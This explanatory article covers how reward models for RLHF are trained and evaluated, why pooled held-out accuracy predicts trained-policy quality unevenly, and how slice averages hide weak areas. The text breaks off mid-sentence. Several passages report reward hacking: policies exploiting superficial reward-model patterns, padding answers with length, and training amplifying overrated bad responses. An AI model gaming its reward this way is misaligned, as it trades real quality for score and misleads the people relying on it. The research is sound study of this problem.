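# Why pooled held-out preference accuracy can hide reward model failures

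## Reward models, preference pairs and how accuracy is computed

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher the better people would like the response. Most reward models are language models whose last layer has been changed to output a score instead of predicting the next word. Chatbot developers use them because people can't grade every response a model writes during training. Instead, people compare a limited number of responses, the reward model learns to reproduce their choices, and it then does the grading. Training a language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

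Developers usually evaluate a reward model by holding out some of the human comparisons and measuring the percentage in which it gives the higher score to the response the human picked. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, observe that reward model benchmarks mostly report this percentage, called accuracy, and doubt that it captures everything that matters in training. Even if a reward model scores the human's choice higher in most held-out comparisons, training a language model heavily enough against it can produce a model that people like less than the original.

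### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with the better one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels can come from people, another language model or an automatic check. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI developed much of the standard procedure using summaries of Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). For each post, they collected summaries from several sources, including the model in training, its starting version and the original poster, and paid labelers to choose the better of two. The dataset they released contains 64,832 comparisons.

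Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. Almost everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking things from paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a labeler picks response $y_1$ over $y_2$ depend on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

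Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the labelers' actual choices come out as probable as possible. For a pair with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is

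$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) = \log\big(1 + e^{\,r(x,y_r) - r(x,y_c)}\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the chosen and rejected responses receive equal rewards. It shrinks toward zero as the chosen response's reward rises above the rejected one's, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the rejected response's reward is much higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

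The predicted choices and the loss depend only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 to all of those scores changes neither. A score of 2.1 therefore has no meaning on its own, and the loss does not make scores comparable across prompts. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point after training by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* advises against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value. It recommends looking instead at held-out accuracy, calibration (whether responses given an 80% chance of being preferred are preferred 80% of the time) and the behavior of the resulting language model. Of these, accuracy has received most of the attention.

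### Counting correct pairs

A model can memorize its training pairs, so developers measure accuracy on a held-out set of pairs not used in training. Stiennon and colleagues held out about 5% of their 123,169 posts. Such a split guards against little besides memorization, because the held-out pairs normally come from the same labelers, working under the same instructions on responses from the same sources. Public benchmarks differ more from the training pairs. For *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues assembled 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users, and checked them for overlap with twenty tests that developers commonly run on finished language models.

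Over $N$ held-out pairs, pairwise accuracy is the share in which the chosen response gets the higher score:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x_i, y_{c,i}) > r(x_i, y_{r,i})\,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Razin and colleagues define accuracy slightly more generally, as the probability that the score difference has the same sign as the true difference in quality for a pair drawn from a stated distribution. The distribution belongs in the definition because a reward model's accuracy depends on the population of prompts and responses on which it is measured.

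Take five held-out pairs with invented scores, three from ordinary chat and two from mathematics:

| Pair | Slice | Chosen | Rejected | Lead of chosen | Correct? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chat | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 | Yes | 0.17 |
| 2 | Chat | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.64 |
| 3 | Chat | 0.9 | −1.1 | 2.0 | Yes | 0.13 |
| 4 | Math | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.47 |
| 5 | Math | 0.6 | 1.8 | −1.2 | No | 1.46 |

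The reward model ranks four of the five pairs correctly, so accuracy is 80%. Pair 2 counts as much as pair 3, although its chosen response scores only slightly above the rejected one. Pair 5 counts as one miss whether the rejected response leads by 0.01 or by 12. The loss does depend on the size of the error, and pair 5 alone contributes about half of the total. Pair 4 counts as correct even though its chosen response scores below the rejected responses in pairs 1 and 2, because accuracy only compares responses to the same prompt. Multiplying every score by ten would not change the accuracy.

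The 80% is a pooled accuracy, computed over all the pairs together with each pair counted once. A slice is a subset of the pairs that share some property, here the subject. The reward model gets 100% on the chat slice and 50% on the math slice, so the unweighted mean over slices is 75%. Pooling gives the larger slice more weight, while the unweighted mean weights every slice equally, which means a few pairs in a small slice can noticeably change the result.

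The two averages can differ by several percentage points on real data. The top model on the *RewardBench 2* leaderboard in 2025, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored 98.4% on 495 prompts that test whether a response answers the question asked. On 160 prompts with precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u", it scored 66.3%. Its unweighted mean over the five domains with an ordinary accuracy score is 84.7%. Pooling the same results by prompt raises the figure to 89.2%, because the model's two weakest domains are also the two smallest. Malik and colleagues report the unweighted mean with a sixth domain included. That domain has questions with many right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and its own scoring rule, which also depends on the size of the score gaps.

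Outside that sixth domain, their benchmark gives each prompt one chosen response and three rejected ones, and an item counts as correct only if the reward model scores the chosen response above all three. Random scoring would be right 25% of the time, compared with 50% for pairs, so an accuracy of 70% is a much stronger result here than on pairs. Malik and colleagues found that models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the older RewardBench, which uses pairs. They attribute the drop to harder material, but the format must account for some of it, since adding rejected responses to an item can only make it harder to get right.

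### What a reward model is for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change. When Malik and colleagues tested reward models this way, they drew 16 responses per prompt.

Reinforcement learning does change it. In this setting researchers call the language model the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The cycle then repeats with the altered policy. The quantity to maximize is normally the average reward minus a penalty:

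$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy at the start, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. For each response the new policy writes, take the logarithm of how many times likelier that response has become than it was at the start, then average over responses. If nothing has changed, the result is zero. A response that has become four times as likely costs $\beta \ln 4$, or about 0.07 with the $\beta$ of 0.05 that Malik and colleagues used in their main PPO runs. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the responses close to those the reward model saw in training.

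Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective and gets rid of the reinforcement learning. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the derivation. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes the objective above has an exact form,

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that one can minimize directly over the policy, given a set of preference pairs.

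DPO therefore needs pairs but no separate reward model. In practice, developers often use a reward model to make the pairs. They sample several responses from the policy, score them all, and label a high scorer "chosen" and a low scorer "rejected". A ranking error by the reward model then becomes a wrong label in the DPO training data.

In all three uses, the developer optimizes the reward model's score, called the proxy reward, in the hope of raising the gold reward. The gold reward is whatever an experiment treats as the truth, which might be fresh human judgments or the scores of a second, usually larger, reward model. Overoptimization means optimizing the proxy past the point where the gold reward stops rising or begins to fall, as happened when Stiennon and colleagues optimized summaries too hard against an early reward model. The problem predates learned rewards. Gehrmann (2025), in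 *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, describes earlier systems that were rewarded for word overlap with a reference text and ended up writing disfluent text with high scores.

### Why accuracy became the standard

The direct way to test a reward model is to train a policy with it and ask people to judge the results, but this takes a lot of compute and human labor. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to fine-tune their 6.7-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning, not counting the human evaluation of its summaries. Comparing several reward models fairly multiplies the work, since each may need its own training settings. Measuring accuracy takes only one pass of the reward model over each held-out response, without training a policy, and the same pairs can be reused for every later model. Accuracy also doesn't depend on the zero point or scale of the scores,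 which are arbitrary and would otherwise make two reward models hard to compare.

Measuring accuracy takes little compute, which also allows experiments that would be infeasible with full training runs. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. To check their benchmark against actual use, Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-n but only 17 with PPO. One likely reason for the difference is that PPO takes more compute. Another is that PPO is awkward to run when the policy and the reward model split text into tokens differently, so they left such models out.

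### Preference rewards beside checks and rubrics

Learned preference scores are no longer the only source of reward. For some prompts a program can check the answer, and training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* contrasts a request to explain opportunity cost, where the score has to come from learned preferences about clarity and completeness, with a request for the sum of all primes below 20, where the reward is 1 if the answer is 77. Rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, fall between these two approaches. A language model checks a response against each criterion and combines the results into a score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards beyond checkable answers but make training depend heavily on the quality of the checker.

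Several recent systems combine all of these. Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, used fixed rules, a trained reward model and a critique model in *GLM-4.5* (2025), drawing on both human and AI feedback. *GLM-5* (2026) again combined rules with two kinds of learned scorer, one that outputs only a score and one that writes out an evaluation. Zhipu found that the score-only models make training steadier and more efficient, but that policies exploit superficial patterns in them more easily.

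The division of labor is clearest in the post-training of LongCat-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Meituan. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the rewards used for each type of prompt. Math and code prompts get a correctness check and a length reward. General writing prompts get a length reward, a rubric score and a score from an independent reward model meant to capture fluency, coherence and overall quality. When the rubric score falls below 0.5, the team caps the reward model's score at the rubric score so that it can't override the rubric.

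For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the conventional reward model with a generative one, meaning a language model that reasons about a response before scoring it. The policy itself serves as the reward model, and DeepSeek trains its judging and writing together, using rubric-guided data and only a small set of human annotations. It is hard to tell from outside how common such arrangements are. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but cautions that companies often document these practices only in part. The same measurement problem applies to generative judges, since developers can test them on the same labeled responses as any other reward model. Malik and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 this way, asking each model either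 to pick the best of four responses or to rate them one at a time, and kept whichever method gave the better accuracy.

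## How well accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy

To test whether accuracy predicts the quality of the final policy, researchers measure several reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs, optimize the same starting policy against each model, and judge the resulting policies by other means, such as human votes or benchmarks. They usually report the correlation between accuracy and policy quality across the reward models. Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear trend. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only whether more accurate reward models tend to give better policies.

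Published correlations between reward model accuracy and the quality of the trained policy range from 0.87 to clearly negative values. Much of this variation comes from differences in which reward models the researchers compared and how they optimized policies against them.

### Early evidence, 2022 to 2024

The most favorable early result concerns validation loss, which is the training loss computed on held-out pairs and usually falls as accuracy rises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labelers to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They held out 10% of the pairs and trained smaller reward models of many sizes on the rest. A small reward model with a lot of data can reach the same validation loss as a large one with less, and they hypothesized that two such models would withstand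 optimization equally well. They tested this by running best-of-n with n = 1,000 and comparing validation loss with the gold reward of the selected responses. They describe the result as "some weak evidence" for the hypothesis. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons had a loss near chance, and optimizing against them raised the gold reward very little. With more data, both the loss and the gold reward improved.

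The conditions were nearly ideal for a held-out measure because the gold model labeled every pair without noise, the test pairs came from the policy itself, and the comparison covered only best-of-n.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared reward models by their effect on a policy trained with PPO. They trained four reward models, with 13 or 70 billion parameters, on either UltraFeedback (about 61,000 pairs labeled by a language model) or a larger mixture of human, web and synthetic data. The policy was Tulu 2 13B, an openly released chat model that averaged 56.8 on their benchmarks before PPO.

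| Reward model | RewardBench score | Best-of-16 average | Policy average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

Training the 13B reward model on the larger data mixture raised its RewardBench score by almost 19 points, but the resulting policy was 0.6 points worse. The 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback performed best in both best-of-n and PPO, but its advantage in PPO was only 0.6 points, mostly from grade-school math.

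Four reward models are too few to estimate a correlation, and there are at least two reasons to expect small differences between their policies. First, the policy average includes tests that preference training hardly affects. When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 preference datasets, the factuality scores stayed within about a point of each other, so even a much better reward model had little room to improve them. Second, the PPO prompts came from UltraFeedback. At both sizes, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback gave the better policy, which may reflect the matching prompts more than the reward model's general quality.

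In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made a stronger claim, reporting that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train small T5 language models to answer ambiguous factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied accuracy by changing how long each reward model trained, which gave a range of 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. On all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

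The evidence for this paradox is weak. The graders were three more reward models, with accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, so they were hardly better than the best reward models under test. A policy can lose under such a grader because the grader is wrong. There are also presumably more reward models in the middle of the accuracy range than at the top, so when results are noisy, the best one will often come from the middle by chance. Chen and colleagues note that they used one dataset, one family of policies and one reward model architecture. Their results do support the weaker claim that the most accurate reward model available is not necessarily the best one to train with.

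### Policy regret

A disappointing policy doesn't always mean a bad reward model. Sometimes the training algorithm could not have improved the policy much whatever the reward. Policy regret separates the two by comparing the policy with what optimization could have achieved using the gold reward. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, define it as

$$\text{regret}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - J(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi')}$$

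where $J$ is a policy's average gold reward, and the maximum and minimum run over all policies within a given KL divergence of the starting policy. Regret is 0 for the best policy within reach and 1 for the worst.

Nobody can search over all those policies, so they estimate the loss with a quantity that they call the normalized drop ratio:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

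Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies were optimized with identical settings, one against the proxy and one against the gold reward. Suppose optimizing the gold reward raises it from 2.0 to 5.0, and optimizing the proxy raises the gold reward to 4.1. The ratio is 2.1/3.0, or 0.7, so the proxy achieved 70% of the possible gain. A high ratio is good, despite the name. Wen and colleagues write that accuracy correlates positively with regret, meaning that more accurate reward models preserve more of the gain.

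The experiment used ten reward models, all trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference data, but with a different share of the labels flipped for each. One policy was then optimized against each reward model. Any of the ten models can serve as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, so ten policies give 90 pairings. Accuracy in each pairing is the proxy's agreement with the gold model on the pairs in RewardBench.

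The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the normalized drop ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Among the policies compared, the one from the most accurate proxy had an average reciprocal rank (one divided by its rank) of 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. A policy that always came second would score 0.5. Choosing a proxy by accuracy therefore usually gives a good policy, but often not the best one.

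These correlations probably overstate how well accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy. The ten reward models share an architecture and a dataset, and differ only in the amount of random label noise. Reward models from different developers also differ in their systematic errors, such as how much they favor long answers. A policy can exploit a systematic error more easily than a random one.

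Wen and colleagues then tried to improve the prediction by changing the test set:

- Collecting five responses per prompt instead of two raised the Spearman correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. Replacing accuracy with a rank correlation over the five raised it a little further, to 0.677 and 0.688. These gains are real but small, and no larger than the spread they report for the two-response baseline, about 0.04 to 0.05.
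- For a fixed total number of responses, it was generally better to have more responses per prompt than more prompts. When they instead fixed the number of human comparisons, extra responses helped only for best-of-n, and the benefit ran out quickly.
- Taking the test responses from the model they were about to optimize did not consistently help.
- The quality of the responses mattered more. Pairs of a middling and a poor response predicted best-of-n well, while pairs of a good and a middling response predicted PPO well. A likely reason is that PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model has to distinguish among better responses.
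- For PPO, the correlation fell steadily as they rewrote a larger share of the test prompts, even when the rewriting kept the meaning.

Calibration error was a much worse predictor than accuracy, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. Among the measures that need only held-out responses, ranking measures were clearly the most useful.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect accuracy to work, at least in a simple case. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$. Gao and colleagues show that when optimization raises the proxy reward by some amount, the gold reward rises on average by a fixed share of it,

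$$s = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Under the same assumptions, accuracy depends only on that share:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{s}$$

An accuracy of 75% then means that half of the apparent gain is real, and an accuracy of 90% means that about 90% of it is. If reward models erred only in this way, developers would need no measure other than accuracy, and the gold reward would never fall while the proxy reward rose.

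Wen and colleagues' measurements don't follow this curve. When they used one reward model as gold and the others as proxies, best-of-n optimization against the proxies caused almost no decline in gold reward. When they used another model as gold, the gold reward eventually declined for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. The difference must come from errors that are not independent noise, and two reward models with the same accuracy can have very different amounts of such error.

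### Human votes on nine policies

Synthetic gold rewards don't show whether people would notice the difference. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this with human votes in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They used each of nine well-known reward models to build a DPO dataset for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The response the reward model ranked highest became the chosen one, and another picked at random by rank became the rejected one. They trained a policy on each dataset and put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. They collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

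Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, combines 16,038 earlier human votes from the same website with questions that have checkable answers in fields such as math and coding. On those questions, the reward model should prefer a correct response to an incorrect one.

| Reward model | Arena score of its policy | Accuracy on human votes (%) | Accuracy on checkable answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
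| Athene 70B | 1216 | 66.6 | 69 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 | 64.6 | 62 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 | 62.1 | 60 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 | 59.1 | 64 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 | 60.6 | 61 |
| Skywork 8B | 1176 | 62.4 | 61 |
| Skywork 27B | 1173 | 56.6 | 56 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 | 61.0 | 63 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1172 | 59.3 | 61 |

The original Llama model scored 1178. Four of the nine reward models therefore produced policies that people liked no better than the original, and the largest reward model produced the lowest-scoring policy.

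Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on human votes predicted policy quality best, ahead of accuracy on checkable answers and several more elaborate statistics. They report correlations of up to 0.77 for the benchmark as a whole. Another possible predictor was whether a reward model ranks 20 chatbots in the same order as the voters do. Skywork's 27B model matched the voters' ranking almost perfectly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95, but it agreed with individual votes only 56.6% of the time, and the policy trained with it ended near the bottom. Training uses comparisons between individual responses, so it makes sense that accuracy on individual pairs is a better predictor than agreement about whole chatbots.

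Nine reward models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, however. By the usual approximation, a measured value of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The Arena scores are also noisy. Each has a margin of error of about 10 points, while the whole range covers 44 points, which corresponds to the best policy winning about 56% of votes against the worst. The correlation can also depend heavily on a couple of reward models. Across all nine rows of the table, the Pearson correlation between human-vote accuracy and Arena score is 0.71, but it drops to 0.28 without the two Athene models, which four members of Frick's team had helped to build.

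RewardBench did worse. Its scores correlated negatively with the votes, so the reward models that ranked higher on the most popular benchmark of the time tended to give worse policies. The choice of reward models explains part of this. Frick and colleagues deliberately picked high scorers from RewardBench because these would be the hardest to tell apart, and a narrow range of scores weakens a correlation even when the underlying relationship is unchanged. If $r$ is the correlation over a wide range, and $u$ is the spread of scores in the narrow set divided by the spread in the wide one, the new correlation is approximately

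$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.80 drops to 0.55 if the spread halves, and to 0.32 if it falls to a quarter.

A narrow range can push a correlation toward zero but can't alone make it negative. With so few reward models, chance could make it negative. Another possibility is that developers had tuned their reward models to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues later found a sign of this. Scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for models Malik's team had trained without aiming at either benchmark.

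### The same reward models in best-of-n and PPO

*RewardBench 2* covers 113 reward models of very different quality, so it avoids both the small sample and the narrow range. Malik and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.87 between a reward model's benchmark score and its best-of-n results, averaged over seven tests of math, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge and instruction following. This is the strongest evidence in favor of accuracy, and many developers care about best-of-n sampling.

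How well accuracy predicts results depends on the model that wrote the responses. Here it was an early version of Tulu 3 8B, from before its preference training. Stronger models got so many of the 16 responses right that choosing among them with a more accurate reward model made little difference, and results on the various tests stopped correlating even with each other.

The PPO runs all started from the same Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 over nine tests. Nine of the 17 reward models were, like the policy, built on Tulu models, and were trained on data that included the PPO prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but all nine raised the policy's average to between 59.5 and 60.7, about the level of a version trained with DPO on similar data. The policy averaged 60.2 with the lowest-scoring reward model and 59.8 with the highest-scoring one.

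Another three reward models were bad on purpose, because Malik and colleagues had trained them on flipped labels. The last five were mismatched, with a different base model or different training prompts. Whether accuracy appears to predict PPO results depends almost entirely on which of these groups one includes. The correlations below follow from the published results of the individual runs:

| Reward models included | Correlation with best-of-n | Correlation with PPO |
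|---|---|---|
| 9 matched | 0.71 | −0.26 |
| 9 matched, 5 mismatched | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| 9 matched, 3 bad | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| All 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

When the sample includes the three bad reward models, accuracy appears to predict PPO performance very well. The worst of them has an accuracy of 6.1, far below chance, and lowered the policy's score to 38.0. Without those three, the correlation is negative. Accuracy identifies reward models that will ruin a policy, but it is little help in choosing which of several decent ones will train the best policy.

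How well accuracy predicts policy quality also depends on the algorithm. Across the nine matched reward models, accuracy has a correlation of 0.71 with best-of-n performance and −0.26 with PPO performance, although the reward models, starting policy and benchmark are the same. Best-of-n only requires the reward model to choose correctly among given responses, which is what accuracy measures. In PPO, the reward model's errors also affect what the policy writes next. The size of the rewards also affects how PPO learns, and Razin and colleagues attribute part of the gap between accuracy and training results to how widely the scores are spread. The DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues is closer to best-of-n, since the reward model scores responses from the original policy once and is not used again. They caution that their correlations may not hold for PPO.

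The scoring method may also have reduced the differences among the PPO results. Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate version of each policy across a variety of training settings. Under this rule, a reward model that first improves the policy and then makes it worse can look as good as one that never makes it worse.

### A good reward model for a different policy

Three of the five mismatched reward models were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and these had the highest benchmark scores of all 17, from 69.5 to 72.6. They also performed best in best-of-n sampling. But the policies trained on them with PPO scored only 54.5 to 56.4. The reward model with the highest benchmark score improved the policy by 0.4 points, while the matched reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark improved it by 6.1.

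Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B come from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training, so the mismatch that hurt performance was not extreme. The other two reward models in the group were built on Tulu but trained only on preference data from Skywork, whose prompts differed from those in the PPO runs. Their policies reached 57.0 and 58.5, also below every policy from a matched reward model. Malik and colleagues repeated the PPO runs for the mismatched group with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. The problem was also not visible in scores on the original RewardBench and two other benchmarks.

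It is unclear why the mismatch hurts, and with five reward models it is hard to separate the effect of the base model from everything else that varies. Even so, Malik and colleagues sensibly recommend that people running PPO apply the training recipe of a leaderboard's top reward model to their own base model and data, rather than download the model itself.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work mostly supports the view that accuracy is more useful when the test pairs resemble the intended use. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tests how well different ways of computing accuracy predict the gain in gold reward from policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the gain, and choosing a reward model by it led to high regret. Accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy was substantially more predictive.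 Trends on training prompts were similar with a different prompt dataset and with a different gold reward model. As in most of these experiments, the gold reward came from a model, so the finding is more about agreement between reward models than about human judgment.

This agrees with the Tulu results, where reward models trained on other prompts did worse, and with the drop in correlation that Wen and colleagues saw after rewriting test prompts. General benchmarks may still be useful, because choosing a reward model for best-of-n across many subjects is a different problem from choosing one for PPO on a single set of prompts.

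In *Libra*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) report a strong correlation between reward models' accuracy on a math test and results in reinforcement learning. The reward models judged whether answers to 204 hard problems, written by five reasoning models, were correct. The test measures accuracy on single answers instead of pairs, which suits the task because the policy also gets credit for correct answers. Accuracy also varied widely, from 73.7% to 78.7% for models that reason before judging and from 55.1% to 69.1% for the others.

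The range of accuracies was much narrower in *R-Align* (2026), which studies reward models that write a rationale before giving a verdict. Their accuracies on the HelpSteer3 benchmark all fell between 73% and 76%, and the correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained policies was only 0.37. A weak correlation is unsurprising with such a small range. But a stricter score that also checks the rationale still distinguished the same reward models, and its correlation with policy quality was 0.95. Evidently, some of the verdicts counted as correct had faulty rationales.

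*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, also reports that its scores correlate better with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. Such claims deserve some caution because the strongest correlations in this literature tend to come from the people introducing the benchmark or score, who also choose the reward models, policies and final tests. The negative result for RewardBench 2 came from researchers using a different setup, and the same check would be useful for the newer benchmarks.

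In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), RewardBench scores broadly tracked reward model quality, but a higher score did not reliably lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts. The paper compares reward models of several sizes by using each to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, gave the best ArenaHard results, even after a correction for style. It also gave about 3% higher accuracy on a math competition than the 7-billion-parameter reward model did, while coding results differed by less than 1%. Susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more than RewardBench score. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, whereas answer length stayed much more stable with the largest one.

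## How an average over sources and behaviors hides weak ones

A reward model's accuracy is usually an average over chat, math, code, safety and other kinds of prompts. Two reward models with the same average can fail on different kinds of prompts, and policies trained against them will then go wrong in different ways. This is one reason pooled accuracy predicts the trained policy's behavior so unevenly.

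### Pooled accuracy as a weighted sum

Suppose a test set has $N$ pairs, of which slice $k$ contains $n_k$, and the reward model's accuracy on that slice is $a_k$. Its pooled accuracy is

$$A = \sum_k w_k\, a_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{n_k}{N}$$

Each slice's weight in the pooled accuracy is its share of the pairs. That share depends on how many comparisons of each kind the developer collected, which may have little to do with how much each kind matters.

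Take a test set with 9,000 chat pairs and 1,000 safety pairs:

| Reward model | Chat accuracy | Safety accuracy | Correct pairs | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 75% | 6,750 + 750 | 75.0% |
| B | 78% | 48% | 7,020 + 480 | 75.0% |

Both models rank 7,500 pairs correctly, but B does worse than a coin flip on safety. With nine chat pairs for every safety pair, a gain of 1 point on chat offsets a loss of 9 points on safety. A reward model could get every safety pair wrong and still reach 75% if it scored 83.3% on chat. In general, a model with a pooled accuracy of $A$ can get every pair wrong in a slice that makes up $1 - A$ or less of the data. At 90%, this could happen in any slice with up to a tenth of the pairs.

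Pooling can also reverse a comparison. Suppose that two developers test their reward models on different mixtures:

| Reward model | Chat | Safety | Pooled, half and half | Pooled, nine to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80% | 60% | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| D | 78% | 55% | 66.5% | 75.7% |

If C's developer uses the half-and-half mixture and D's developer uses the nine-to-one mixture, they will report 70.0% for C and 75.7% for D. Model D is worse on both slices but looks almost 6 points better, an example of Simpson's paradox.

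When two reward models are scored on the same test set, a model that wins on every slice also wins overall, because the slices have the same weights for both. Public benchmarks therefore prevent a model from winning on every slice but losing overall. This can still happen with in-house test sets, whose composition can change with every new batch of comparisons. A shared test set also doesn't settle which model is better when each wins on some slices, because the answer depends on the weights.

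### Why the test weights can be the wrong ones

A developer who knows what users ask for can collect test prompts in the same proportions, but the mix of responses still changes as the policy learns. The policy can gain reward by producing responses that the reward model overrates, so training tends to make the kinds of responses it misjudges more common than they were in the test set.

The formula for the optimal policy shows how large this effect can be. Relative to the starting policy, it multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose that 1% of the starting policy's responses show some bad behavior, and that the reward model scores these 0.2 higher than all the others. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, the bad responses gain a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, over the rest. Their share becomes

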